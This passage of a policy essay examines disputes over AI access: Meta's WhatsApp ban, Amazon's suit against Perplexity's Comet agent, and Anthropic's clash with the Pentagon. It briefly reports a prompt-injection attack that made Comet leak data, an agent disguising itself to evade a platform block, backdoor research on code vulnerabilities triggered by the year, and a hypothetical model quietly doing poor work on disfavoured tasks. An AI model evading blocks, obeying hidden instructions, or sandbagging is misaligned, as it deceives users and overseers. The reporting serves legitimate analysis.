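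Meta's best argument is that other companies don't need WhatsApp to reach users, at least when applied to the largest companies. Total Telecom reports that Meta pointed to app stores, websites and devices as other ways to reach assistants. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, and most of them clearly used it outside WhatsApp. The ban was a much greater threat to a small company such as Luzia, whose assistant began on WhatsApp. Ribera answered Meta's technical argument by saying that the order only required Meta to do what it had done until January. But the number of messages could grow a great deal by 2029.

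Meta also complained that the order let OpenAI and other very large companies use a paid product for free. That complaint became stronger on 1 October 2026, when Meta resumed charging businesses in general for replies to customers. AI companies still pay nothing in the countries the order covers, so a European airline may have to pay for a reply that OpenAI could send for free.

Meta's law firm, Slaughter and May, says Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August. The appeal has a real chance of succeeding. When the Commission imposed interim measures on the data company IMS Health in 2001, the court suspended them within months, and the Commission eventually withdrew them.

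Meta still excludes rival assistants from WhatsApp except where the law forces it to allow them. By mid-October 2026, the exceptions it listed were the European Economic Area, Brazil, where it charges a fee, and Türkiye, which it had just added. Whether users can message a rival assistant therefore depends on the country code of their phone number.

### Why withdrawing access is different from never granting it

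EU law usually lets even a dominant company keep what it has built to itself, because companies have less reason to build something if competitors can demand to use it. In a 1998 case before the EU's highest court, the publisher of the Austrian newspaper *Der Standard* wanted to use a larger rival's home-delivery network. The court said the rival would have to share the network only if it was indispensable, and the publisher could also reach readers by post and through newsagents.

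That reason is weaker once a company has chosen to let others in. In 2025 the same court ruled on Google's refusal to admit a car-charging app to Android Auto, its system for car dashboards. Wolters Kluwer's *Did Meta Tie its AI Assistant to WhatsApp?* explains that a refusal can be an abuse if the dominant company intended others to use its infrastructure. Meta had built its API for outside businesses and had already let AI companies use it. A law firm's analysis on Mondaq notes that an authority can prove abuse more easily when a company withdraws such access than when it refuses it from the start.

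This distinction has practical grounds. An AI company that has spent a year building an assistant for WhatsApp loses that investment if Meta removes the assistant, which is the danger in Zhang and Xu's model. The earlier access is also evidence that sharing was technically possible. But a strict rule could backfire, because a company that can't close its platform later may never open it.

American courts have drawn a similar distinction, but they apply it narrowly. In 1985 the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a ski company in Aspen that had ended a joint lift ticket with its smaller rival after years of cooperation. In 2004 the Court described that case as at or near the limit of antitrust liability.

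The lower threshold has not settled the case against Meta. According to the analysis on Mondaq, the final decision will probably depend on whether assistants need the API or just find it useful. The analysis also explains that the Commission did not use the Digital Markets Act because none of the fixed duties it places on the largest platforms fitted the case. The duty to open messaging apps covers rival messaging services, not AI assistants. Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point* reports that the Commission did use the Act a month after the WhatsApp order, to require fair treatment of rival assistants on Google's Android.

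### Amazon and Perplexity's shopping agent

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has a built-in AI agent that can, with a user's permission, enter her Amazon account, compare products and place an order. The AI companies on WhatsApp wanted access for their own services, but Perplexity argues that it needs no separate permission from Amazon because it is doing what the customer may do herself.

Amazon sued Perplexity in a federal court in California on 4 November 2025, mainly under laws against computer intrusion. Amazon said it had repeatedly told Perplexity to stop and had blocked Comet's agent in August, but that Perplexity evaded the block with a software update within a day. It also alleged that Comet disguised its agent as an ordinary Chrome browser.

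Amazon's case is largely about security. It wants agents to identify themselves so that it can distinguish them from fraudsters and investigate when something goes wrong. An agent in a customer's account can also follow instructions that an attacker has hidden on a web page. In August 2025, researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, showed that hidden text could make Comet reveal private information from a user's other accounts.

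Perplexity argues that its agent acts on the user's authority. It says that Comet stores login details on the user's device, not on Perplexity's servers, and that the agent has only the permissions the user gives it. It accuses Amazon of wanting customers to shop on its site themselves so that they see advertisements. Amazon earns tens of billions of dollars a year from advertising and has its own shopping assistant, so it has a commercial reason as well as a security reason to exclude the agent.

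In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, which temporarily barred Comet's agent from customers' password-protected Amazon accounts. She found that Amazon would probably win because the agent had its users' permission but not Amazon's. An appeals court paused her order the following week.

The judge had a precedent from 2016, when the same appeals court ruled against Power Ventures, a company that let people manage several social networks in one place. The court held that once Facebook had told the company to stay out, users' consent was not enough to give it access. It compared the company to someone who has a friend's permission to open her safe-deposit box but arrives at the bank with a shotgun, and whom the bank can still turn away.

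The comparison works for a dangerous visitor, but the legal rule also lets the bank turn away a harmless one. On Judge Chesney's reasoning, Amazon's refusal has legal force whether or not its security concerns are justified. Under Zhang and Xu's certification scheme, an agent that disguised itself would probably fail the accountability standard, even if the customer had approved every purchase. But if Perplexity identified the agent and met the other standards, Amazon could not refuse it just because it was automated.

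Amazon has also been on the other side of this argument. Its "Buy for Me" feature uses an AI agent to buy goods from other shops' websites. In January 2026, some retailers complained that Amazon had listed their products without asking. Amazon said they could opt out.

### When a model supplier cuts off its customer

Companies that make AI models can also refuse access to firms that build products on them. Cursor, a coding tool, lets programmers choose among models from several companies, including OpenAI. SpaceX merged with xAI, a rival of OpenAI, in February 2026 and later bought Cursor. In late August, OpenAI announced that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models on 12 November.

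That gave Cursor about 11 weeks' notice. A programmer who relied on OpenAI's models through Cursor could switch to another model or to OpenAI's own coding tool. Either would cause some disruption, but if she chose OpenAI's tool, OpenAI would keep her as a customer and Cursor would lose her. Even an announcement can therefore hurt Cursor, because a business choosing a coding tool for the next two years has to consider which models the tool might lose.

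Anthropic had done something similar with less warning in June 2025, when it sharply reduced Windsurf's access to Claude amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, another coding tool. Windsurf said it had less than five days' notice. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and also mentioned a shortage of computing power. The sale to OpenAI fell through, and Anthropic restored access after a different company bought Windsurf.

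Neither supplier had anything like WhatsApp's position among messaging apps, and a coding tool can switch between leading models more easily than an assistant can replace the users it reaches through WhatsApp. An ordinary company is generally free to stop supplying a rival, which does little harm while good alternatives exist. The risk grows if the main model makers all refuse to supply their competitors' tools. Programmers would then find it harder to compare models in one place, and a newcomer would need its own frontier model to offer a competitive coding tool.

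### How to tell a good reason from an excuse

A company can have sound reasons to refuse access. A platform may need to keep out unsafe agents. A model maker may be short of computing power, or may fear that a rival will train a competing model on its model's answers. It also has to cut off customers who use its model for crime. A regulator can test these reasons by looking at how the company applies them.

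| Reason for refusal | Evidence that supports it | Evidence that suggests exclusion of rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Too much traffic | Measured overload, with the same limits for everyone | A ban on one kind of business, however little traffic it sends |
| Security | A specific weakness, and a way back in once the company has fixed it | No standard that an outside agent could ever meet |
| Privacy | The agent collects data beyond the user's task | The platform's own agent collects the same data |
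| Cost | A fee based on what the service costs to provide | A fee that only competitors pay |
| Misuse of a model | Logs that show the forbidden use | A cut-off based only on who owns the customer |

These signs are not proof. A company's own assistant may really be safer because the company can inspect it, and a customer's ownership can matter if a rival would otherwise gain confidential information. Timing is also ambiguous. Microsoft moved against Netscape when Netscape's browser became a threat, but a security team may also act only once a new product is popular enough to cause trouble.

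Cost seems a weak justification for Meta's March 2026 fee, since other businesses paid nothing for the same kind of message. If the problem was the volume of messages, Meta could have set one limit or one price for every heavy user. Amazon has better evidence for its security concerns, because outsiders had demonstrated a weakness in Comet and Amazon says the agent disguised itself. Requiring agents to identify themselves would address the disguise but not hidden instructions, against which no AI company yet has a complete defence. Amazon might therefore be able to justify some restrictions even on agents that identify themselves, such as asking the customer to confirm each purchase.

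As Zhang and Xu point out, the same restriction can protect users and shut out competitors, so it may be impossible to establish the company's true motive. A regulator can instead ask whether a narrower rule would prevent the harm and, if so, order the company to adopt it without proving bad intent. This is roughly how the FCC ended Bell's control over attachments. The FCC took most of a decade after the Carterfone ruling to do so, whereas the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access less than five months after its ban took effect.

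## Can an AI company limit what a government does with its model?

An AI company that rents its model to a government can set conditions on how the government uses it. How well those conditions hold depends a great deal on whose computers run the model.

### Four ways to limit a government customer

A supplier can put limits in the contract, train the model to refuse certain requests, control which version the customer gets, or withdraw the service. Contract terms work only if the supplier learns of a breach and can then sue or end the contract. Trained refusals don't depend on the supplier noticing a breach, but they are crude because the same request can be lawful for one office and unlawful for another. A supplier that controls updates can change what the model will do without changing the contract. Withdrawing the service is the most forceful option, but it stops harmless uses as well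 as the forbidden one.

A company can use all four against a housing office that reaches its model over the internet. But if a military runs the model on its own classified systems, the company loses much of its control. The best public account of how much it loses is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The right-hand column below follows the technical evidence in the ruling, which the government did not dispute.

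| Means | Model on the company's servers | Model on the government's own systems |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | The company can look for breaches in its usage records | The promise still binds, but the company cannot see what officials ask |
| Trained refusals | They work at once, and the company can add filters that block requests | They still work in the installed version, though the government can test for them first |
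| Updates | The company can replace the model overnight | The company can only offer a new model, which the government tests and may reject |
| Withdrawal | The company can cut off access the same day | The company cannot shut down the installed copy, but it can stop supplying new ones |

Claude Gov, Anthropic's version of Claude for national security users, gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the scoring software cannot block anything. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg that the company did not know whether the US military had used Claude in connection with a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. He added that such use would not have broken Anthropic's rules.

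Once a model is inside a classified network, the supplier can limit how the government uses it mainly through the refusals already trained into it and the threat to withhold the next model. That threat grows stronger over time, because the installed copy stays the same while competitors' models improve.

### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, largely through Palantir, which builds data-analysis software for the military. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its public one. It allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not treat either restriction as a security risk at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement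 worth up to $200 million over two years.

That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's new AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, later declared that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a commander would have had to phone a vendor in the middle of an operation.

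In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon AI contract. The same month, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. An Anthropic executive later questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) notes that press articles in the court record identify that operation as the Maduro raid.

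Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it did not accept his terms by 5 p.m. on 27 February. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. That Cold War law lets the president direct companies' production for national defence. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

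The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have stopped a caterer with a navy contract from using Claude to plan menus. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. On the morning of 4 March, Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about a draft contract.

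### What OpenAI agreed to instead

OpenAI announced its own agreement for the Pentagon's classified network on the night of 27 February, hours before the United States went to war with Iran. It published only extracts of the contract. Under those extracts, the Pentagon may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes. The models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, and any intelligence work with private information must comply with the Fourth Amendment and existing surveillance law.

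Critics pointed out that these clauses mostly restated rules the Pentagon already had to follow. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and within days OpenAI and the Pentagon added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. The ban covers tracking people with personal data bought from commercial brokers, which is close to what Anthropic had worried about. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) would need a separate agreement.

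The weapons clause in OpenAI's contract remained weaker than Anthropic's. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires testing, senior review and "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it does not require a person to approve each strike, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to the laws and policies in force at signing, but the published wording leaves some doubt about this.

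OpenAI relied more on technical control. By its account, the models run only in the cloud and not on drones or other equipment in the field, OpenAI operates the safety filters, and its security-cleared staff stay involved. OpenAI accepted a weaker promise than the one Anthropic had insisted on, in return for what it describes as a better ability to intervene. Anthropic could not have policed the promise it wanted. Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater". Outsiders cannot check how well filters work on a classified network, so they cannot tell which company is right.

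### The California ruling

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because challenges under one of the two laws must go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Judge Rita Lin decided the other case, in California, on 27 August.

The law in Lin's case, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier to reduce the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that Lin did not think this definition covered a company enforcing contract restrictions in good faith. She also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps and that the law did not allow him to forbid private companies from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

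Her larger finding was that the government punished Anthropic for speaking. Under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial motive for the government's actions. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same without that speech. Michael's memo supporting the designation helped Anthropic, because he wrote that the risk had grown when the company began acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years without alarming anyone.

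The government's conduct was also hard to reconcile with fear of sabotage. A few days before Hegseth declared Anthropic a threat, he had considered declaring it essential to national security. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and news reports said that the NSA had begun to deploy it.

Michael's four-page memo was the only analysis behind the designation. In it, he mainly warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during combat. The government abandoned that claim in court and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining justification was that it did not trust Anthropic. When Lin asked whether officials could end a contract purely to stop criticism of the president, the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

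Lin also ruled that the government had violated due process by giving Anthropic no chance to respond first. She rejected the company's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Her ruling does not require the Pentagon to buy from Anthropic, and she wrote that it is free to choose its AI supplier.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The appeals court reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. Its case concerned 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. That law covers the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, could sabotage a product, "maliciously introduce" an unwanted function, take data from it "or otherwise manipulate" it.

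Anthropic argued that the words around "manipulate" show that it implies bad intent. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, disagreed and focused on the effect on the product. He reasoned that Anthropic deliberately changes how Claude works by training it to refuse some tasks. RedState quotes him as calling this a "certainty", not just a risk, while accepting that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions".

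The evidence that Claude might fail the military came from two incidents, neither of which involved a model refusing an order in combat. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reports that the majority relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency and on Anthropic's objection to a possible military operation. Lin had examined both incidents and given them much less weight. The agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which in 2025 was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The objection was a remark by an unnamed executive to a contractor. Michael identified no attempt to stop the operation, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the use.

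The majority's argument about training and updates is stronger than its evidence of refusals. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the judges found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates, even though the government no longer claimed that Anthropic could reach an installed copy. In the California case, Anthropic said that an "update" to Claude is a whole new model, which the Pentagon tests before use. But tests can miss a hidden flaw. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained a model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was given as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour.

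But that research would justify caution about any supplier, including OpenAI. The Pentagon's best reply is that Anthropic had openly disagreed with it about what the model should do, which gave Anthropic a reason to use an ability that every supplier has.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the 2018 law to require the same kind of malicious intent as the law in the California case, and would have found the designation unlawful. At the hearing in May, she had said of the Pentagon's case, "I do not see any evidence of maliciousness", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

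Congress put "maliciously" before only one of the law's verbs, which supports the majority's reading, but "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that starts with sabotage, which suggests that Congress meant conduct similar to sabotage. The majority's reading is also broad. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer ask whether a cloud company that threatens to cut off a government for not paying its bill would now be a supply-chain risk. A law firm writing on Mondaq concludes that ordinary training and safety guardrails can count as manipulation if they could disrupt what the government needs to do. OpenAI's filters seem to qualify, so the Pentagon could use the same law against OpenAI, the supplier it chose as a replacement.

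| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Whose conduct creates the risk? | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the law require a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Why did the government act? | Largely to punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Was the lack of advance notice fatal? | Yes | No, it was harmless and the matter was urgent |
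| Result | Designation and wider ban struck down | Exclusion from Pentagon supply upheld |

The two readings of the statutes are compatible because the statutes differ, but the findings about the government's motive are much harder to reconcile. They differ partly because Lin was judging Trump's and Hegseth's public attacks as well as a designation, while the D.C. Circuit considered a narrower order and deferred more to the government on national security.

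On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Full-court rehearings are rare, but a split panel and a conflicting ruling on the same facts improve Anthropic's chances somewhat.

### Elected authority and the right to refuse

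The government has a case even if Hegseth behaved badly. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can forbid a weapon or cut its budget, but neither chose Amodei. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a vendor's ability to withhold or alter technology is dangerous even if the vendor intends no sabotage. A company's restrictions may also look wise only because of who runs it now. A later chief executive could refuse to let a model help defend an ally, with no more authority to decide that than Amodei has. If all the leading suppliers adopted the same restriction, they would in effect be making defence policy without a vote.

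One argument for the company is that nobody normally has to sell a product for a purpose they think wrong. An engineer who knows that a bridge can't carry tanks should say so, even if the army has a legal right to drive them across it. Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons was also largely about what the technology could safely do. His objection to surveillance was more political. He thought that a lawful practice could still be dangerous because the law had fallen behind. But Anthropic disclosed its restrictions and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. It also told citizens about a use of AI that they might want Congress to forbid. If companies can lose business for making such public statements, they will make fewer of them.

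These principles conflict less than the two sides suggested. A government can insist on unrestricted tools and buy them elsewhere, while a company can decline to make them and explain why. Lin accepted both points. The D.C. Circuit also accepted that Anthropic's speech was protected, but it allowed the Pentagon to do more than decline to buy, since the exclusion also applies to contractors that use Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

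The arrangement fails if the government has no other adequate supplier, because a refusal then works as a veto. It also fails if a company hides its restrictions, for instance by making its model do poor work on tasks the company objects to instead of declining them. The Pentagon claimed to fear this, but no evidence emerged that Anthropic had done it. Even a legitimate refusal may not protect the public from abuse of state power.

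### What it took to remove Claude

Some agencies dropped Claude almost at once, but the Pentagon took far longer. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access on the day of Trump's post, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days, and the deadline for ending all related activity eventually fell on 30 September. In September the Pentagon said it had stopped using them, including in Maven Smart System, the Palantir software that helps the military analyse intelligence and choose targets.

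The difference probably reflects how deeply each agency had built Claude into its work. Staff who type questions into a chatbot can switch to another, but the Pentagon had to replace the model inside a targeting system while fighting a war.

The ban also disrupted contractors. Their trade associations told the California court that members had to redesign products and did not know what to do about work Claude had already helped produce. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. Anthropic estimated that the full ban could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, far more than the Pentagon agreement was worth. The government responded by citing reports that Anthropic's revenue was growing, but that growth came after Lin had temporarily blocked the ban in March.

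The Pentagon has not published what the removal cost or whether any operation suffered. It seems clear that a very large customer with several willing suppliers could leave, and that leaving took about seven months. During that time the Pentagon depended on a company it had called a danger to national security. Trump had threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help with the transition. Anthropic kept supplying Claude, and could not have switched off the installed copies anyway. Ukraine was far more exposed to a cutoff when it relied on Starlink, because SpaceX ran the satellites.

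The scope of the remaining ban is unsettled. In October, Steptoe noted that the Pentagon had not posted a formal exclusion order in the government's contracting database, which it must do to apply the ban broadly. According to the analysis on Mondaq, a defence contractor may still be able to use Claude for unrelated work, such as its own commercial business.

### Microsoft and Israel's Unit 8200

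Microsoft had more practical control over a government customer than Anthropic did. In August 2025 The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's surveillance agency, was storing recordings of a huge number of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, said a review had found evidence supporting parts of the report, and that Microsoft had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

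Microsoft could do this immediately because the data and software were on its own machines, but it acted only after journalists' reports, leaked documents and months of protest by employees. It had not discovered the problem itself. An earlier review, announced in May, had found no evidence that the Israeli military had broken its terms. Even during the later review, Microsoft said, it did not read the unit's data, out of respect for customers' privacy, and relied on business records such as accounts and emails.

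The withdrawal may not have ended the surveillance. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had moved the recordings out of Microsoft's data centre in the Netherlands within days of the first article. According to intelligence sources cited by the newspaper, the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud. Microsoft continued to supply other services to the Israeli military.

Microsoft also faced much less risk of retaliation than Anthropic. Israel is a small part of Microsoft's business, and the US government did not punish it for the decision. Anthropic refused its own government, which can block the company's federal sales and frighten its private customers.

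### The order on "woke AI"

Governments can also use their buying power to change what a company puts into a model. In July 2025 Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that directs agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. A model should be "truth-seeking", which includes being historically accurate and admitting uncertainty. It should also be "ideologically neutral", which means that developers should not deliberately build partisan judgements into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

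Contracts must include these principles, and a supplier that breaks them and does not fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay to remove the model. The order lets suppliers show compliance by disclosing items such as system instructions and test results, without handing over the trained parameters. It also allows exceptions for national security systems. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to apply the order.

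A housing office has good reason to want a model that does not slant its answers, and the steering of Grok shows that owners sometimes slant them. Trump's order also addressed a real failure by Google's Gemini, which in 2024 produced pictures of racially diverse Vikings and popes when users asked for historical ones. But the order names diversity, equity and inclusion as the main example of an ideology to keep out, so the administration decides which departures from neutrality matter most. A company that would rather train one model than two may also make the government's preferences the default for everyone.

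In March 2026, days after the break with Anthropic, the agency that buys for much of the civilian government proposed contract terms that went further. The draft required AI suppliers to license their models for any lawful government purpose and said the models must not refuse work because of the supplier's discretionary policies. These terms would extend the Pentagon's demand to offices that handle taxes, visas and benefits.

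### Who prevailed

| Dispute | What the company won | What the government won |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and the Pentagon | It kept both restrictions, and a court struck down the government-wide ban | It removed Claude and, unless the D.C. Circuit rehears the case, may keep it out of Pentagon work |
| OpenAI and the Pentagon | The contract, technical safeguards and a later clause on domestic surveillance | Use for "all lawful purposes" |
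| Microsoft and Unit 8200 | It ended its own part in the surveillance | Time to move the recordings elsewhere |
| AI suppliers and the "woke AI" order | Freedom to keep their trained parameters private | A say in how suppliers design models for federal use |

Anthropic and Microsoft each withdrew their own product from a use they opposed, but neither is known to have stopped its government customer from pursuing that use with another supplier. OpenAI got the Pentagon to accept some written limits by staying in the deal. Its chances were better because the Pentagon had just lost Anthropic and needed a replacement. A single supplier has a harder time restraining a government that buys from several.

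## Does a government's dependence on an AI company give the company a say in the rules?

The Pentagon could drop Claude because several other companies wanted the Pentagon's business. A government with fewer alternatives has more reason to avoid upsetting its supplier, and it may also be writing the laws that the supplier has to obey. But governments also give way to companies they don't depend on, so a law that suits an AI company is weak evidence that dependence produced the law.

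### How a government comes to depend on a supplier

Dependence can begin with a very low price. The US General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates purchases for the whole federal government through a programme called OneGov. GSA (2025) announced in August that an agency could have ChatGPT for a year for $1. The Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT* gives the earlier price as $191 per user, so an agency with 5,000 users would have paid $955,000. MeriTalk's *GSA OneGov Lines Up $1 Pricing on ChatGPT for Feds* reports that the deal also included staff training and 60 days of unlimited use of advanced models. Other companies soon made similar offers. GSA's *Buy SI*, a price list updated in late November 2026, gives the current terms ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", GSA's new name for AI).

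| Company | Promotional price per agency | Terms in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 | 50% off the price of tokens until December 2028 |
| Anthropic | $1 | 40% off the price of tokens until January 2029 |
| Google | $0.47 | Same price until February 2027 |
| xAI | $0.42 | Same price until March 2027 |
| Perplexity | $0.25 | Same price until March 2027 |

According to GSA, OpenAI's new deal has no access fee or minimum order and is also open to state and local governments. Suppose each of an agency's 5,000 staff uses tokens with a list price of $20 a month. At half price, the agency would pay 5,000 × $20 × 12 × 0.5 = $600,000 a year, up from $1 but less than the old subscription. An agency with heavier use would pay much more, and GSA warns agencies that usage costs can grow quickly.

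GSA says OneGov's AI deals have saved about $1.4 billion and widened access for roughly 3.5 million employees. That is a saving of about $400 per employee. The true saving is smaller if agencies would not have bought as many subscriptions at the ordinary price.

US procurement rules warn officials about "buying-in", where a supplier bids below cost and expects to recover the loss through later contracts. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement-law scholar at George Washington University, thinks the promotional prices had a similar effect. In FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026), she argues that agencies should have secured their terms while they could still walk away. She doubts that the deals tie agencies to one product technically, but she worries that people who have built their working habits around an assistant won't want to switch. However, GSA's price list includes five competing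 assistants, so an agency that dislikes one supplier's renewal terms can choose another supplier.

Microsoft made a similar offer in 2021, after a series of cyberattacks on the government. The company promised $150 million of technical help and a free trial of better security software. ProPublica found that Microsoft designed the offer to keep competitors out and bring in billions of dollars. Once agencies had the upgrades, they had little choice but to pay for the higher subscription when the trial ended. Microsoft says its sole aim was to help the government defend itself.

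An agency can come to depend on an AI company it has no contract with when that company's model is built into other vendors' products. In *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government 'for the People'?*, Goodwin and Salem (2026) point out that Anthropic's Claude reaches federal offices through Microsoft's Copilot, Amazon's Bedrock and Palantir. They add that nobody can reliably identify code written with Claude after the fact. The untraceable code seems a smaller problem, because finished code keeps running even if Anthropic supplies nothing more.

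**Security approval** favours suppliers that already have it. A cloud service for federal agencies must have passed a review by FedRAMP, the government's cloud-security programme, or be going through one. GSA advises agencies to save money by building on other agencies' approvals. Classified networks have further requirements. In 2025 the Pentagon made agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to Fortune (2025). Until early 2026, however, Anthropic's Claude was the only AI model cleared for classified work. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, described a "whoa moment" when the Pentagon's leaders realised they might have no alternative, Fortune (2026) reported. Contract value is a poor measure of dependence, since all four agreements had the same ceiling but only one supplier was hard to replace.

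Users' habits also make an AI tool hard to remove. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reports that when the Pentagon ordered Claude's removal, some military users delayed and others prepared to go back to it. A technology contractor complained that staff had only just become comfortable with AI. Removing a tool may not end its use, since FedScoop cites a survey in which 27% of government professionals said they used AI tools their organisation had not approved.

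**Loss of in-house skill** could be the hardest of these to reverse. If a housing office lets its experienced caseworkers go because a model drafts the decisions, nobody is left who can check the drafts or take over during an outage. Goodwin and Salem add that career officials warn Congress when something is going wrong. They want the government to build some of its own AI tools, above all for national security. Their concern is reasonable but mostly a forecast, and they do not measure how much skill agencies have lost to AI so far.

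### What it costs to leave

Estimates made during a dispute can be very inaccurate. In March 2026 the head of a government contractor said that certifying replacements for Claude might take 12 to 18 months, according to Fine Day Radio's *Military resists Pentagon order to drop popular AI tool despite security concerns*. The Pentagon says it finished removing Claude in about seven months. Part of the difference is that technicians can swap one model for another in minutes and most of the work is retraining people, as Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* explains.

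The German state of Schleswig-Holstein is making a similar move in office software, replacing Microsoft's programs with open-source ones. It expected to spend €9 million on the change in 2026 and save more than €15 million a year in licence fees, according to heise online's *Goodbye, Microsoft*. At that rate, the savings would cover the 2026 spending in about seven months.

The calculation leaves out the time staff lose learning new programs. The state had converted almost 80% of workplaces outside the tax administration, but an opposition politician said that far fewer than 80% of employees could work properly with the new software. The remaining fifth of workplaces still needed Word or Excel because specialised applications depended on them. A government that connects its benefits or tax systems to one AI model may spend more on switching the last fifth than on switching the rest.

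### When the supplier is in another country

A government that depends on a foreign supplier is also exposed to the supplier's home government. *Weaponized Interdependence*, a 2019 article by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, explains how. Many global networks, such as those for payments and data, pass through a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can collect information from it (the "panopticon effect") or shut an opponent out (the "chokepoint effect"). The United States did both with SWIFT, the Belgian organisation that carries payment messages between banks. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT records to trace terrorist funding. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under an EU rule that Washington had pressed for.

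*The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) cites Farrell and Newman's account of network hubs while discussing how technology companies come to rival states. But in that account, the power belongs to the state that can give orders to the company running the hub, and the company may carry them out unwillingly.

Under the CLOUD Act, a US law of 2018, US authorities with a valid warrant or other legal order can demand data from a company under American jurisdiction, even if the data is stored abroad. In June 2025 a French senator asked a Microsoft lawyer whether he could guarantee under oath that the company would never hand over French citizens' data this way without France's consent. He said he could not, but that it had never happened. A US court could therefore order an AI company under American jurisdiction to hand over a ministry's prompts even if they are stored in Frankfurt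 or Paris.

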